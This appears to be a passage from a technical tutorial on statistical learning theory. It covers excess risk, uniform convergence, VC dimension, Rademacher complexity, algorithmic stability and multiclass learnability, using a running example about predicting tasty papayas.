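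*Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) adds a term for learners that only approximate ERM. Their excess risk is the excess risk of the exact ERM hypothesis plus the optimization error, which is the true error of the hypothesis the learner found minus that of the ERM hypothesis. When computing time is the limit, roughly minimizing empirical error on all the data can give a lower true error than precisely minimizing it on part of the data.

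### What a larger class changes

Let H_k contain every rule that answers 0 at the bottom of the scale and changes its answer at most k times on the way up. H_1 is the class of thresholds. The labels in world B change 19 times, so H_19 contains a perfect rule for that world. For odd k up to 19, the best rule in H_k has error 0.025 × (19 − k) there.

Now take one model, the threshold at 0, and compare it with the best rule in larger and larger classes.

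| Class | Bayes error | Approximation error | Excess risk | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H_1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| H_9 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| H_19 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model is the same in every row. Only the benchmark changes, which moves error from the approximation column to the excess-risk column. An excess risk of 0.05 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the class. A class with a single hypothesis gives an excess risk of 0 on every distribution, even with no data. The class of all rules has no approximation error, but the no-free-lunch theorem rules out an agnostic guarantee for it.

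Enlarging the class helps only if the learner can then find a better rule, and that takes more examples. The VC dimension of H_k is k, so by the formula (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², with δ = 0.05 and the same ε, learning H_19 takes about 5.5 times as many examples as learning H_1. The larger class is worth the extra examples in world B, where the guaranteed error drops from 0.50 to 0.05. It doesn't help in world A, because the best rule in H_19 is still the threshold at 0.5, and ERM would use the extra changes of answer to fit flipped labels.

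A smaller class can never have a lower L* than a class that contains it. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) applies this to models that people can read and understand, such as short lists of rules. If the interpretable models are a subset of a larger class, the difference between the two values of L* is the error added by requiring interpretability, leaving estimation error aside. But a user cares about the total error, which is L* plus estimation error. The larger class may have a larger estimation error, so the interpretable model can still be more accurate.

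Sterkenburg points out that the theory gives proven limits on the estimation error, but that keeping the approximation error small depends on what the user knows about the problem. A newcomer who expects papayas to get steadily better as they soften has a reason to choose thresholds that doesn't come from the theorems.

A learner can try to avoid the choice by letting the class grow with the data. Structural risk minimization (SRM) searches a sequence of classes such as H_1, H_2, H_3 for the rule that minimizes the training error plus a penalty that increases with the VC dimension of the class. With enough papayas from world B, it would choose a rule with 19 changes. If the sequence is rich enough, the true error of SRM approaches the Bayes error on every distribution. But the speed depends on D, so the newcomer cannot tell how close it is after 1,000 papayas. Even a rule that memorizes the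 sample and answers 0 everywhere else approaches the Bayes error on every distribution, if the possible inputs can be listed one by one. SRM also has an excess-risk bound at each sample size, but that bound depends on which class in the sequence contains the best hypothesis, which is also unknown.

### When training error, true error and excess risk come apart

World B has a high L* and a small excess risk. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) gives two examples in which these two quantities are as far apart as they can be. The examples use a general setting due to Vapnik, where a loss function assigns a loss to each pair of a hypothesis and an instance, and instances need not have labels. In both examples, an instance is a number between 0 and 1, and a hypothesis is any finite set of such numbers.

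In Example 1, a hypothesis has a loss of 1 when the new number is not in its set and 0 when it is. If D is uniform on the whole interval, a finite set has probability zero of containing the next number, so every hypothesis has a true error of 1. L* is therefore also 1, and every learner has an excess risk of 0. ERM returns the numbers in the sample (or any finite set that includes them), so its training error is 0. A learner can therefore have zero training error and zero excess risk but a true error of 1.

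The problem in Example 1 is not learnable. Suppose N numbers are drawn at random and kept secret, and D chooses uniformly among them. The set of all N numbers is finite and has zero error, so L* = 0 here. A sample of size m contains at most m of the numbers, and whatever finite set the learner returns will almost surely contain none of the rest. Its true error is then at least 1 − m/N, which is 0.99 when N is 100 times m, so no sample size works for every N.

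Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a general result. If a problem is learnable, any two of these properties of a learning rule on a given distribution imply the third: as the sample grows, its training error approaches the lowest in the class, its excess risk goes to 0, and its generalization gap goes to 0. In Example 1, ERM on the uniform distribution has the lowest possible training error and no excess risk, but its generalization gap stays at 1, so the problem is not learnable.

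Example 2 reverses the loss, so that a hypothesis has loss 1 when the new number is in its set. The empty set always has loss 0, so L* = 0 on every distribution, and always returning the empty set learns the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider another rule, which returns the empty set if any number appears twice in the sample and otherwise returns the sample. On the uniform distribution, numbers practically never repeat, so the rule returns the sample. Its training error is 1, the worst possible, and its true error is 0.

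This rule is universally consistent, which means that its expected excess risk goes to 0 at a rate that holds for every distribution. If D is spread over ten numbers, any sample of eleven contains a repeat, so the rule returns the empty set. If D is spread evenly over a trillion numbers, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain no repeat, and the rule returns the set of sampled numbers, which has a probability of one in a billion. For the cases in between, the true error has been shown to be at most of order ln(m/δ)/√m with probability at least 1 − δ, where m is the sample size.

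The remaining case is the rule that labels every papaya tasty, which in world A is the threshold at 0. If a learner always returns the same hypothesis, Hoeffding's inequality implies that its generalization gap shrinks to 0 as the sample grows. This holds on every distribution, whether or not the problem is learnable, but the learner's excess risk may stay large.

| Case | Training error | True error | L* | Excess risk | Learnable problem? |
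|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, ERM on the uniform distribution | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Example 2, the rule that checks for repeats, on the uniform distribution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| World A, always the threshold at 0 | About 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | Yes |

The instances in Examples 1 and 2 have no labels, so neither example is a binary classification problem. Each becomes a special case of one if every number gets the same label (1 in Example 1, 0 in Example 2) and each set labels its own members 1 and everything else 0. But a binary classification guarantee must hold for distributions with any labels. Finite sets can label any finite collection of points in every possible way, so their VC dimension is infinite and the classification problem is not learnable. Example 2 is learnable only because its loss in effect fixes every label at 0.

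Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that in learnable classification problems, a universally consistent rule must also have nearly the lowest training error in the class and a gap between training and real error that shrinks to zero. This applies to rules that return a member of H, but an improper learner, which can return a model outside H, can violate it even for thresholds. The labels in world B contain no randomness, so the memorizing learner that Ben-David and colleagues designed for fixed labels applies there. Its training error is 0 and its excess risk is at most 0.05, but it is wrong on 45% to 50% of new papayas because exact softness values almost never recur.

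## How does uniform convergence turn training error into a bound on true error?

The newcomer can use training error to tell world A from world B only if that error is close to the true error of whichever threshold the learner picks. Uniform convergence guarantees this, given enough examples.

### One sample for every hypothesis

*Understanding Machine Learning* defines the property in two stages. A sample S is ε-representative if |L_S(h) − L_D(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H. The class H has the uniform convergence property if there is a function m_UC(ε, δ) such that, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every distribution D and every sample size of at least m_UC(ε, δ), the sample is ε-representative with probability at least 1 − δ. In symbols:

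P(for every h in H, |L_S(h) − L_D(h)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

The words "for every h in H" stand inside the probability. Hoeffding's inequality gives a weaker statement, with the same words outside it:

for every h in H, P(|L_S(h) − L_D(h)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

In the weaker statement, the samples on which training error is far from true error can differ from one hypothesis to another, so it gives no guarantee for a learner that chooses its hypothesis from the data. Under uniform convergence, the samples on which this happens for at least one hypothesis in H have a total probability of at most δ. On every other sample, training error is close to true error for whichever hypothesis in H the learner picks.

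Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues put the words outside the probability, as Zheng and colleagues do. Both groups also discuss bounds based on the VC dimension, which would be pointless for the weaker property, so they presumably meant the stronger one.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, studied when the frequencies of a whole class of events in one sample approach their probabilities together. They warned that this can fail "even in the simplest of examples". It can fail for the class of all open sets of numbers between 0 and 1. Given any sample of softness values, we can put a tiny open interval around each one. Together these intervals form an open set that contains the whole sample, but their total length can be as small as we like. If softness is uniformly distributed, this set has a frequency of 1 in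 the sample and a probability of almost 0. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each open set chosen before the sample is drawn.

### The union bound for a finite class

For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality and one more step are enough. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. For each h, the probability of a gap larger than ε is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). Adding this up over all the hypotheses gives

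P(some h in H has |L_S(h) − L_D(h)| > ε) ≤ 2|H|·exp(−2mε²).

The right-hand side is at most δ when

m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²).

With a million hypotheses and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to 3,501 examples, against 738 for one fixed hypothesis. The million-fold larger class needs less than five times as many examples because |H| appears only inside a logarithm. At this ε, making the class ten times larger adds about 461 examples. For the thousand rules that label papayas by coin flips, 2,120 examples are enough to keep every rule's training error within 0.05 of its true error, with 95% confidence.

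H has to include every hypothesis that the learner might have returned. Suppose the newcomer searches a million rectangles, dislikes the result, and searches a million rules of another kind on the same papayas. H now has two million members, and the required sample size rises by 139 examples. If the newcomer counts only the second million, the bound no longer holds, because the choice of class depended on the data.

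An infinite class makes the right-hand side infinite. *Understanding Machine Learning* describes a "discretization trick" that avoids this. A computer that stores a threshold t as a 64-bit number can represent at most 2⁶⁴ thresholds, so in practice the class is finite and 9,611 examples are enough. With 32-bit numbers the same calculation gives 5,174 examples, although the rules barely change. The book therefore recommends the trick only for rough estimates.

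The union bound is loose because it treats the hypotheses as though no sample could be misleading about two of them at once. Thresholds at 0.500 and 0.501 give the same label to almost every papaya, so nearly the same samples are misleading about both. A better method would count two hypotheses separately only when they label the data differently.

### Shattering and VC dimension

The training error of a hypothesis depends only on the labels it gives to the inputs in the sample. If ten papayas are sorted by softness, a threshold can fall in only 11 places: below all ten, above all ten, or in one of the nine spaces between neighbors. The infinitely many thresholds therefore produce only 11 of the 1,024 possible labelings. The growth function G(m) is the largest number of labelings that H can produce on any m inputs. For thresholds, G(m) = m + 1.

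H shatters a set of inputs if its hypotheses can label them in every possible way. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that H shatters. To prove that H has VC dimension d, one must show that it shatters some set of d inputs but no set of d + 1.

For thresholds, d = 1, because a threshold can label any single papaya either way but cannot label two papayas of different softness in every possible way. No rule of the form "predict 1 if x ≥ t" can give 1 to the firmer one and 0 to the softer one.

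A half-plane rule draws a straight line across the chart of color and softness and calls everything on one side tasty. Three points that do not lie on one line can get all eight labelings, because a line can cut off any one of them or leave all three on the same side. Half-planes can't shatter four points, whatever their arrangement:

- If one point lies inside the triangle that the other three form, no line separates it from all three.
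- If the points are the corners of a four-sided figure, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair.
- If three of the points lie on one line, no other line separates the middle one from the outer two.

So half-planes have VC dimension 3. With n features instead of two, the rules become halfspaces, which have VC dimension n + 1.

The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, but not always. Rules of the form "predict 1 if sin(θx) > 0" have only one parameter, θ, but an infinite VC dimension. With a large enough θ, the curve can oscillate fast enough to match any labels on suitably chosen inputs.

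Once m exceeds d, the number of labelings grows much more slowly. If H has VC dimension d and m > d + 1, then

G(m) ≤ (em/d)^d,

where e is about 2.718. This result is usually known as Sauer's lemma, though several mathematicians proved it independently. On 100 papayas, half-planes can produce fewer than 750,000 labelings out of about 10³⁰. There is no middle ground, as Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed: either G(m) = 2^m for every m, or a polynomial in m limits it.

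### The symmetrization argument

Counting labelings is not enough to make the union bound work. Two hypotheses can agree on the whole sample and still have different true errors, because true error also depends on inputs outside the sample. In work announced in 1968, Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem by comparing the sample with an imaginary second sample.

1. Imagine a second sample S′ of m further examples. Suppose that some hypothesis has a gap of more than ε on S, and pick one such hypothesis without looking at S′. If m ≥ 2/ε², its error on S′ is within ε/2 of its true error with probability at least 1/2. Its error rates on S and S′ then differ by at least ε/2. So the probability that some hypothesis has a gap above ε is at most twice the probability that some hypothesis has error rates on S and S′ that differ by at least ε/2.
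2. Only 2m examples now matter. H can label them in at most G(2m) ways, so there are at most G(2m) patterns of mistakes.
3. All the examples are independent draws from D, so shuffling them and dealing them into two halves again leaves every probability unchanged. For any one pattern of mistakes, the probability that a random deal makes the two error rates differ by at least ε/2 is at most 2·exp(−mε²/8).
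4. The union bound over the G(2m) patterns, together with the factor of 2 from step 1, gives

P(some h in H has |L_S(h) − L_D(h)| > ε) ≤ 4·G(2m)·exp(−mε²/8).

If the VC dimension is finite, G(2m) grows like a polynomial while the exponential factor shrinks much faster, so the right-hand side goes to 0 for every ε. The bound does not depend on the distribution D. With ε = δ = 0.05, about 51,000 examples are enough for thresholds, and about 133,000 are enough for half-planes, using Sauer's lemma. These numbers are larger than necessary, since the discretization trick gives 9,611.

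Sharper proofs have since settled the rate. According to *Understanding Machine Learning*, the number of examples that uniform convergence requires is (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², up to a constant factor. Turned around, the largest gap in the class is at most of order

√((d + ln(1/δ))/m),

which people often shorten to √(d/m). Halving the gap takes four times as many examples. A matching lower bound rules out any better rate that holds for all distributions.

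On a particular distribution, a class can do better than its VC dimension suggests. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also showed that uniform convergence holds on a given D exactly when the expected logarithm of the number of labelings that H produces on m random inputs, divided by m, goes to 0 as m grows. The open sets don't meet this condition when softness is uniformly distributed. But if only ten softness values ever occur, open sets can label a sample of any size in at most 2¹⁰ ways, so they meet it. Checking the condition directly requires knowing D.

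### Rademacher complexity

The VC dimension reflects the worst possible inputs. Rademacher complexity measures the richness of a class on the inputs actually in the sample, so it can be smaller when the data are easier. To define it, give each example a random sign σᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity of H on S is

R(S) = (1/m)·E[ sup over h in H of Σᵢ σᵢ·(loss of h on example i) ],

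where the expectation is over the random signs. It measures how closely the losses of some hypothesis can follow pure noise.

For the 0-1 loss there is a simpler reading. The sum is large when h errs on the examples with a plus sign and is right on those with a minus sign. Flip the labels of the plus examples, and finding the best h becomes ordinary ERM on the altered sample. Each label has a probability of 1/2 of being flipped, so the altered labels are just coin flips. Working this through gives

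R(S) = 1/2 − (average lowest training error in H when coin flips replace the labels).

A class with one hypothesis has R(S) = 0. A class that can fit any labels on the sample has R(S) = 1/2.

With probability at least 1 − δ, as *Understanding Machine Learning* proves, every h in H satisfies

L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + 2R(S) + 4·√(2·ln(4/δ)/m).

For a class that can memorize the sample, 2R(S) = 1 and the bound is vacuous. Otherwise, a user can compute the whole right-hand side from the training data, using the same examples to choose the hypothesis and to bound its true error.

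Computing R(S) exactly would mean averaging over every possible set of signs, but Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, showed that a single random set gives a close estimate when the sample is large. Suppose the newcomer has 10,000 papayas, replaces the labels with coin flips, and finds that the best half-plane still gets 48.5% of them wrong. Their theorems then give 95% confidence that no half-plane has a true error more than about 0.07 above its training error. With the same number of papayas, the 1971 formula gives a margin of about 0.16.

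However, each draw requires running ERM on random labels, which can take too long for the classes people most want to use. Bartlett and Mendelson avoided this for decision trees, neural networks and some other classes by bounding their complexity in terms of the simpler functions they are built from.

Rademacher complexity can also be small when the VC dimension is very large. Halfspaces on a million features have a VC dimension of 1,000,001, so a million examples are too few for a useful VC bound. But suppose the weight vector has length at most B, every input has length at most r, and the loss never changes faster than the weighted sum of the features. Then R(S) is at most Br/√m, however many features there are. With B = 10, r = 1 and a million examples, that is 0.01. The 0-1 loss does not meet the condition on the loss because it jumps. A standard substitute is the ramp loss, which is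 1 for a wrong answer and a fraction for a right answer with a narrow margin. It is never below the 0-1 loss, so a bound on the expected ramp loss also bounds the true error. That bound is based on the training ramp loss, which is usually higher than the training error.

### Why uniform convergence makes ERM an agnostic learner

Uniform convergence bounds the gap between training error and true error, and this also bounds the excess risk of ERM. Suppose the sample is ε/2-representative and ERM returns the hypothesis h_S. We can compare h_S with any other hypothesis h in H.

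1. L_D(h_S) ≤ L_S(h_S) + ε/2, because the sample is ε/2-representative.
2. L_S(h_S) ≤ L_S(h), because ERM chose a hypothesis with the lowest training error.
3. L_S(h) ≤ L_D(h) + ε/2, again because the sample is ε/2-representative.
4. Together these give L_D(h_S) ≤ L_D(h) + ε.

The last inequality holds for every h in H, so L_D(h_S) ≤ L* + ε. If H has the uniform convergence property, ERM is therefore an agnostic PAC learner, and m_UC(ε/2, δ) examples are enough for an excess risk of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million hypotheses with ε = δ = 0.05, that is 14,004 examples, four times the 3,501 needed for a margin of 0.05, because the proof uses a margin of 0.025.

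Sutherland's formula for finite classes gives 13,449 in the same case. The number is smaller because the proof doesn't need full uniform convergence. Step 1 requires that no hypothesis has a training error that is too low, since any of them could be h_S. Step 3 requires that the training error is not too high, but only for the best hypothesis in H, which does not depend on the sample. That makes |H| + 1 possible failures instead of 2|H|.

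Only step 2 depends on ERM. If a learner stops at a hypothesis whose training error is 0.03 above the lowest in the class, its excess risk is at most ε + 0.03. If this gap is unknown, we can't bound the excess risk this way, but we can still bound the hypothesis's true error, because step 1 holds for any hypothesis in H.

### What a user can report

Suppose someone searches a million rules using 14,004 independent examples and picks the one with the lowest training error, which is 0.08. With 95% confidence, uniform convergence guarantees that every rule's training error is within 0.025 of its true error, so the chosen rule's true error is at most 0.105. The agnostic PAC guarantee is that the chosen rule's true error is within 0.05 of the lowest true error in the class, which gives no numerical bound unless that lowest error is known or bounded.

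| | Agnostic guarantee for ERM | Uniform convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the true error | L* + 0.05 | Training error + 0.025 |
| Value in this case | Unknown, because L* is unknown | 0.105 |
| Hypotheses covered | The one that ERM returns | All million, however the learner chose |

The user can compute the second limit from the training error, the sample size, δ and the size or VC dimension of H, without knowing anything about D except that the examples are independent draws from it. That information is enough to tell world A from world B. With 51,000 papayas, a lowest training error near 5% means that the chosen threshold errs at most about 10% of the time, while one near 45% means that it errs at least about 40% of the time.

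The user does not have to choose one class in advance, as long as the list of classes is fixed. In structural risk minimization (SRM), the user can divide the allowed failure probability δ among the classes H_1, H_2, …, for example by giving H_k a fraction 6/(π²k²) of δ, since these fractions add up to 1. The bounds for all the classes then hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The fraction for H_19 is about 0.0017, which adds about 6.4 to ln(1/δ) in its bound. The rule that SRM picks in world B therefore has a numerical bound on its true error.

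Training error can be close to true error even when both are large. If the best of the million rules has a training error of 0.45, uniform convergence places its true error between 0.425 and 0.475, so the bound holds but the rule is nearly useless. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that this often happens with simple classes, whose hypotheses may all fit the data poorly, but whose poor training results reliably predict poor results on new cases.

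## Does agnostic learnability imply uniform convergence?

If a class has the uniform convergence property, ERM learns it agnostically. The converse, that every agnostically learnable class has this property, would let anyone with an agnostic guarantee also bound the generalization gap. It holds for binary classification but fails for some problems with infinitely many labels and for some with a loss other than the 0-1 loss.

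### The fundamental theorem for binary classification

When every label is 0 or 1 and the loss is the 0-1 loss, four statements about a class H are equivalent:

1. H has a finite VC dimension.
2. H has the uniform convergence property.
3. ERM is an agnostic PAC learner for H.
4. Some learner agnostically PAC learns H.

This equivalence is the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. The proof that statement 1 implies statement 2 uses symmetrization, and the proof that 2 implies 3 compares ERM's choice with every other hypothesis. Statement 3 implies 4 because ERM is a learner.

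The step from 4 back to 1 uses the no-free-lunch theorem. If H has infinite VC dimension, then for any learner and every sample size m, the theorem gives a distribution with L* = 0 on which the learner's excess risk is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. No m therefore satisfies the agnostic guarantee for ε = δ = 1/8.

Agnostic learning and uniform convergence also need the same number of examples, (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², up to a constant factor. So if a sample is large enough for an agnostic guarantee, one larger by a constant factor is enough to bound the gap.

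Sterkenburg calls uniform convergence a "wysiwyg" (what you see is what you get) guarantee, because training error is a good indication of true error. Uniform convergence gives a second reason to use ERM. The same limit applies to the gap between training error and true error for every hypothesis, so the hypothesis with the lowest training error has the lowest guaranteed upper bound on true error.

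For predicting numbers with the squared loss, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues report that learnability and uniform convergence are again equivalent, with the fat-shattering dimension in place of the VC dimension. The fat-shattering dimension counts a set of inputs only if functions in the class can predict above and below some reference values by a fixed margin, in every combination.

### Learners that leave the class

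Uniform convergence for H bounds the gap between training error and true error only for predictors in H, but an agnostic learner may return a predictor outside H. The learner with the optimal rate, due to Mathiasen and colleagues, generally returns a predictor outside H.

In World A, a rule's training error can be far from its true error. Suppose the newcomer has 10,000 papayas and a learner returns the threshold at 0.5, which has a true error of 0.05 and a training error of about 0.05. Changing the rule only at the 10,000 sampled softness values can make its training error 0, if it gives the recorded label at each of them, or 1, if it gives the opposite label. The true error stays at 0.05 in both cases because a new papaya practically never has exactly the same softness as a sampled one.

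Both altered rules have an excess risk of 0. A learner that always made either change would still satisfy the agnostic guarantee for thresholds, but its training error would give no information about its true error. Adding the altered rules to H doesn't help, because thresholds with finitely many exceptions can label any finite set of points in every possible way and so have infinite VC dimension.

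For a learnable binary class, ERM and every other proper learner have a gap bound. An improper learner needs a separate argument, and one is available for the learner of Mathiasen and colleagues. Its last step chooses a cutoff for a score, using a third of the data, none of which was used to build the score. Once the score is fixed, the possible cutoff rules have a VC dimension of at most 1, whatever H is, so uniform convergence applies to them. With 153,000 examples in all, that third contains 51,000, which is enough to put the final predictor's error on it within 0.05 of its true error, with 95% confidence.

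### A convex problem that ERM cannot learn

In Vapnik's general setting, where instances need not have labels, learnability doesn't imply uniform convergence. Vapnik knew of trivial exceptions. Any problem, however complex, becomes learnable if we add one hypothesis whose loss is lower than all the others' on every instance. ERM always chooses that hypothesis, even if the training errors of the others are misleading. Vapnik excluded such cases with a stricter definition of successful learning, under which ERM must still approach the lowest remaining error when all hypotheses with error below any chosen level are removed. Success in this sense is equivalent to one-sided uniform convergence, which means that no hypothesis has a training error far below its real error.

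Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found nontrivial exceptions in stochastic convex optimization, where each hypothesis is a vector and the loss is a convex function of that vector with a bounded rate of change.

Suppose the newcomer takes many measurements of each papaya and wants a profile of a typical one. Some measurements are missing. A hypothesis h is any vector of length at most 1. An instance is a pair (x, α), where x lists the papaya's measurements and αᵢ is 1 if the newcomer took measurement i and 0 if it is missing. The loss is

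‖α∗(h − x)‖ = √(Σᵢ αᵢ²(hᵢ − xᵢ)²),

where ∗ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. It is the distance between the profile and the papaya, counting only the measurements taken.

Let x be 0 for every papaya, and let each measurement be missing with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The profile h = 0 then has a loss of 0 on every papaya, so L* = 0. But another profile looks just as good on the sample:

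1. The probability that a particular measurement is missing from all m sampled papayas is 1/2^m.
2. If there are at least 2^m measurements, the probability that at least one is missing from the whole sample is more than 63%. For 10 papayas, 1,024 measurements are enough. If there are infinitely many measurements, the probability is 1 for every m.
3. Let j be a measurement that is missing from the whole sample, and let e_j be the profile with a 1 in position j and 0 everywhere else. Its loss on every sampled papaya is 0, so its training error is 0.
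4. A new papaya includes measurement j with probability 1/2, and then the loss of e_j is 1. Its true error is therefore 1/2.

With infinitely many measurements, at every sample size some hypothesis has a gap of at least 1/2, so uniform convergence fails. ERM could still return h = 0, which also has a training error of 0. To break the tie, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a small term to the loss, 0.01·Σᵢ 2⁻ⁱ(hᵢ − 1)², which pulls every coordinate toward 1. Nothing in the sample penalizes increasing coordinate j, so without the limit on length, that coordinate would reach 1. ERM must therefore return a vector of length exactly 1.

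The true error of any such vector is at least 1/2. The square root of a number between 0 and 1 is at least as large as the number, so the expected loss is at least the expected value of Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ², which is half the squared length of h. The profile h = 0 has a true error of at most 0.01, so ERM fails no matter how many papayas the newcomer collects.

### Regularization and stability

The problem is learnable all the same. Regularized ERM minimizes the training error plus a penalty, (λ/2)‖h‖². Suppose the loss changes by at most L times the distance between two hypotheses, and every hypothesis has length at most B. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that with λ = 4L/(B√(δm)), the excess risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

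(4LB/√(δm))·(1 + 8/(δm)).

The first version of the papaya loss has L = B = 1. With δ = 0.05, a sample of about 128,000 papayas is enough to keep the excess risk below 0.05, however many measurements there are.

The proof bounds how far the minimum moves when one example is replaced, and it doesn't use uniform convergence. The penalty makes the minimized quantity rise by at least (λ/2)r² at distance r from its minimum. Replacing one of the m examples can lower that rise by at most 2Lr/m, so the new minimum is at most 4L/(λm) away from the old one. With 128,000 papayas, λ is 0.05, and replacing one papaya moves the learned profile by less than 0.001.

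The penalty doesn't restore uniform convergence, since e_j still has a gap of 1/2. It also doesn't work by restricting H to shorter vectors. As the sample grows, the limit on length would have to shrink toward 0 if x is always 0 but approach 1 if x is always e_1, and the newcomer doesn't know which case applies. In more familiar methods, such as support vector machines, the penalty takes the place of a limit on length, and that limit gives uniform convergence.

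A learning rule is stable if replacing one training example changes the loss of the learned hypothesis on any instance by an amount that, averaged over which example is replaced, goes to 0 as the sample grows. Unlike uniform convergence, which is a property of the class, stability is a property of the rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a problem in the general setting is learnable if and only if some stable rule has a training error that approaches the lowest training error in the class on every distribution.

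Stability controls the expected gap between true and training error because training error measures the loss on examples used to train the hypothesis, while true error measures it on fresh examples from the same distribution. The expected gap equals the average amount by which the loss on a fresh example falls when that example replaces one in the sample. The expected excess risk is at most this gap plus the expected amount by which the rule's training error exceeds the lowest in the class.

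Both conditions are necessary. A rule that always returns the same hypothesis is perfectly stable but may have a high training error. ERM in the papaya problem has the lowest possible training error but is not stable. If ERM has returned e_j, replacing a papaya in the sample with one that has measurement j forces it to choose another profile, and its loss on the new papaya falls from 1 to 0.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that every learnable problem has a suitable rule by taking any learner that works and running it on only √m of the m examples. Replacing one of the m examples then usually has no effect on the output. Most of the training error also comes from examples the learner never saw, so it is close to the true error. With 10,000 examples and losses between 0 and 1, the learner trains on 100 of them, and the expected gap between training error and true error is at most 0.03.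 Every learnable problem therefore has some rule with a small gap, but the excess risk of this one is what the original learner achieves with 100 examples.

*Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, an earlier conference paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, proved a similar equivalence for a notion of stability that measures the effect of deleting an example instead of replacing it. The two kinds of stability are not interchangeable in general.

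### Two properties that imply a third

The identity behind these results is

excess risk = generalization gap + (training error − lowest training error in H) + (lowest training error in H − L*).

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that in a learnable problem the last term goes to 0 on every distribution. The identity therefore explains their Corollary 19, that in such a problem any two of these properties imply the third: near-minimal training error, vanishing excess risk and vanishing generalization gap.

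If an agnostic learner's training error is close to the lowest in the class, the gap between its training error and its real error therefore shrinks to zero as the sample grows, even where uniform convergence fails. Regularized ERM in the papaya problem is an example.

The corollary's bound will rarely be useful at a particular sample size. For a learner with near-minimal training error and vanishing excess risk on every distribution, the bound on the expected gap after m examples includes three times the excess risk guaranteed after only m^(1/4) examples. With 10,000 examples, that term is three times the excess risk guaranteed after 10.

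### Infinitely many labels

Uniform convergence can also be unnecessary in ordinary classification when the number of labels is unlimited. *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which the inputs are whole numbers. Each hypothesis corresponds to a set A of inputs that is either finite or contains all but finitely many numbers. The hypothesis labels every input in A with the name of A and every other input with a star.

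Suppose the correct label is always the star, and D is uniform over 100m numbers, where m is the sample size. The hypothesis whose set A contains every number not in the sample has a training error of 0, but it is wrong on at least 99% of new inputs. An ERM rule that chooses this hypothesis fails at every sample size.

Another ERM rule, which predicts only labels that have appeared in the sample, learns the problem. In the realizable case, a single example from A identifies the correct hypothesis, because its label is the name of A. If no such example appears, the rule predicts a star everywhere, and its error is large only if A has high probability. For ε = δ = 0.05, 60 examples are enough. The same rule also learns agnostically, using on the order of ln(1/ε)·ln(1/δ)/ε² examples.

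Researchers use several generalizations of the VC dimension for such problems:

- The graph dimension is the largest number of inputs for which some fixed labeling exists such that hypotheses in H can agree with it on any chosen subset and disagree on the rest. It is finite exactly when uniform convergence holds.
- The Natarajan dimension is the largest number of inputs for which there are two labelings, different at every input, that hypotheses in H can mix in every possible way.
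- The DS dimension, named after Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, is the largest number of inputs on which H produces a finite set of labelings where every labeling has, for each input, a neighbor in the set that differs from it only there. It is finite exactly when the class is learnable.

In the example with stars, the Natarajan dimension is 1 and the graph dimension is infinite. With a finite number of labels k, the graph dimension is at most 4.67·log₂(k) times the Natarajan dimension, so learnability again implies uniform convergence. Uniform convergence may still need more examples than learning does. With 100,000 labels, the graph dimension can be up to about 78 times the Natarajan dimension.

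Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification*, point out that some applications have no fixed set of labels, such as recommending products from a growing catalog. They also cite Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's 2014 result that some learnable classes have no proper learner.

Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem of unlimited labels with a two-stage learner. It first finds a short list of candidate labels for each input, so that the best hypothesis rarely predicts a correct label that is missing from the list. It then learns to choose among the candidates. Because the list is short, bounds based on the Natarajan dimension apply in the second stage.

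Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, proved a conjecture from 2014 that settles how many examples the first stage needs. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible sample size for agnostic learning is now

d_DS/ε + (d_N + ln(1/δ))/ε²,

where d_DS is the DS dimension and d_N the Natarajan dimension. Dewasurendra (2026), in *Two Dimensions Govern Agnostic Multiclass Transduction*, found the same dependence on the two dimensions when the learner sees every label in a fixed population except one and has to predict that one. These sample sizes guarantee a small excess risk even when the graph dimension is infinite and no sample size gives uniform convergence.

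### Rates that depend on the distribution

The fundamental theorem requires one sample size to cover every distribution. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, drop this requirement for binary classification. They look for a single learner whose expected excess risk falls at a certain rate on every distribution, with constants that may depend on the distribution. For any class with at least two hypotheses, the best rate is one of four possible rates.

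| Class | Best rate after m examples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Exponential, e^(−m) | A thousand rules for papayas |
| Infinite, with no infinite Littlestone tree | Almost exponential | Thresholds on the whole numbers |
| Infinite Littlestone tree, but no infinite VCL tree | Faster than 1/√m | Thresholds on a continuous scale |
| Infinite VCL tree | Arbitrarily slow | All rules on an infinite set |

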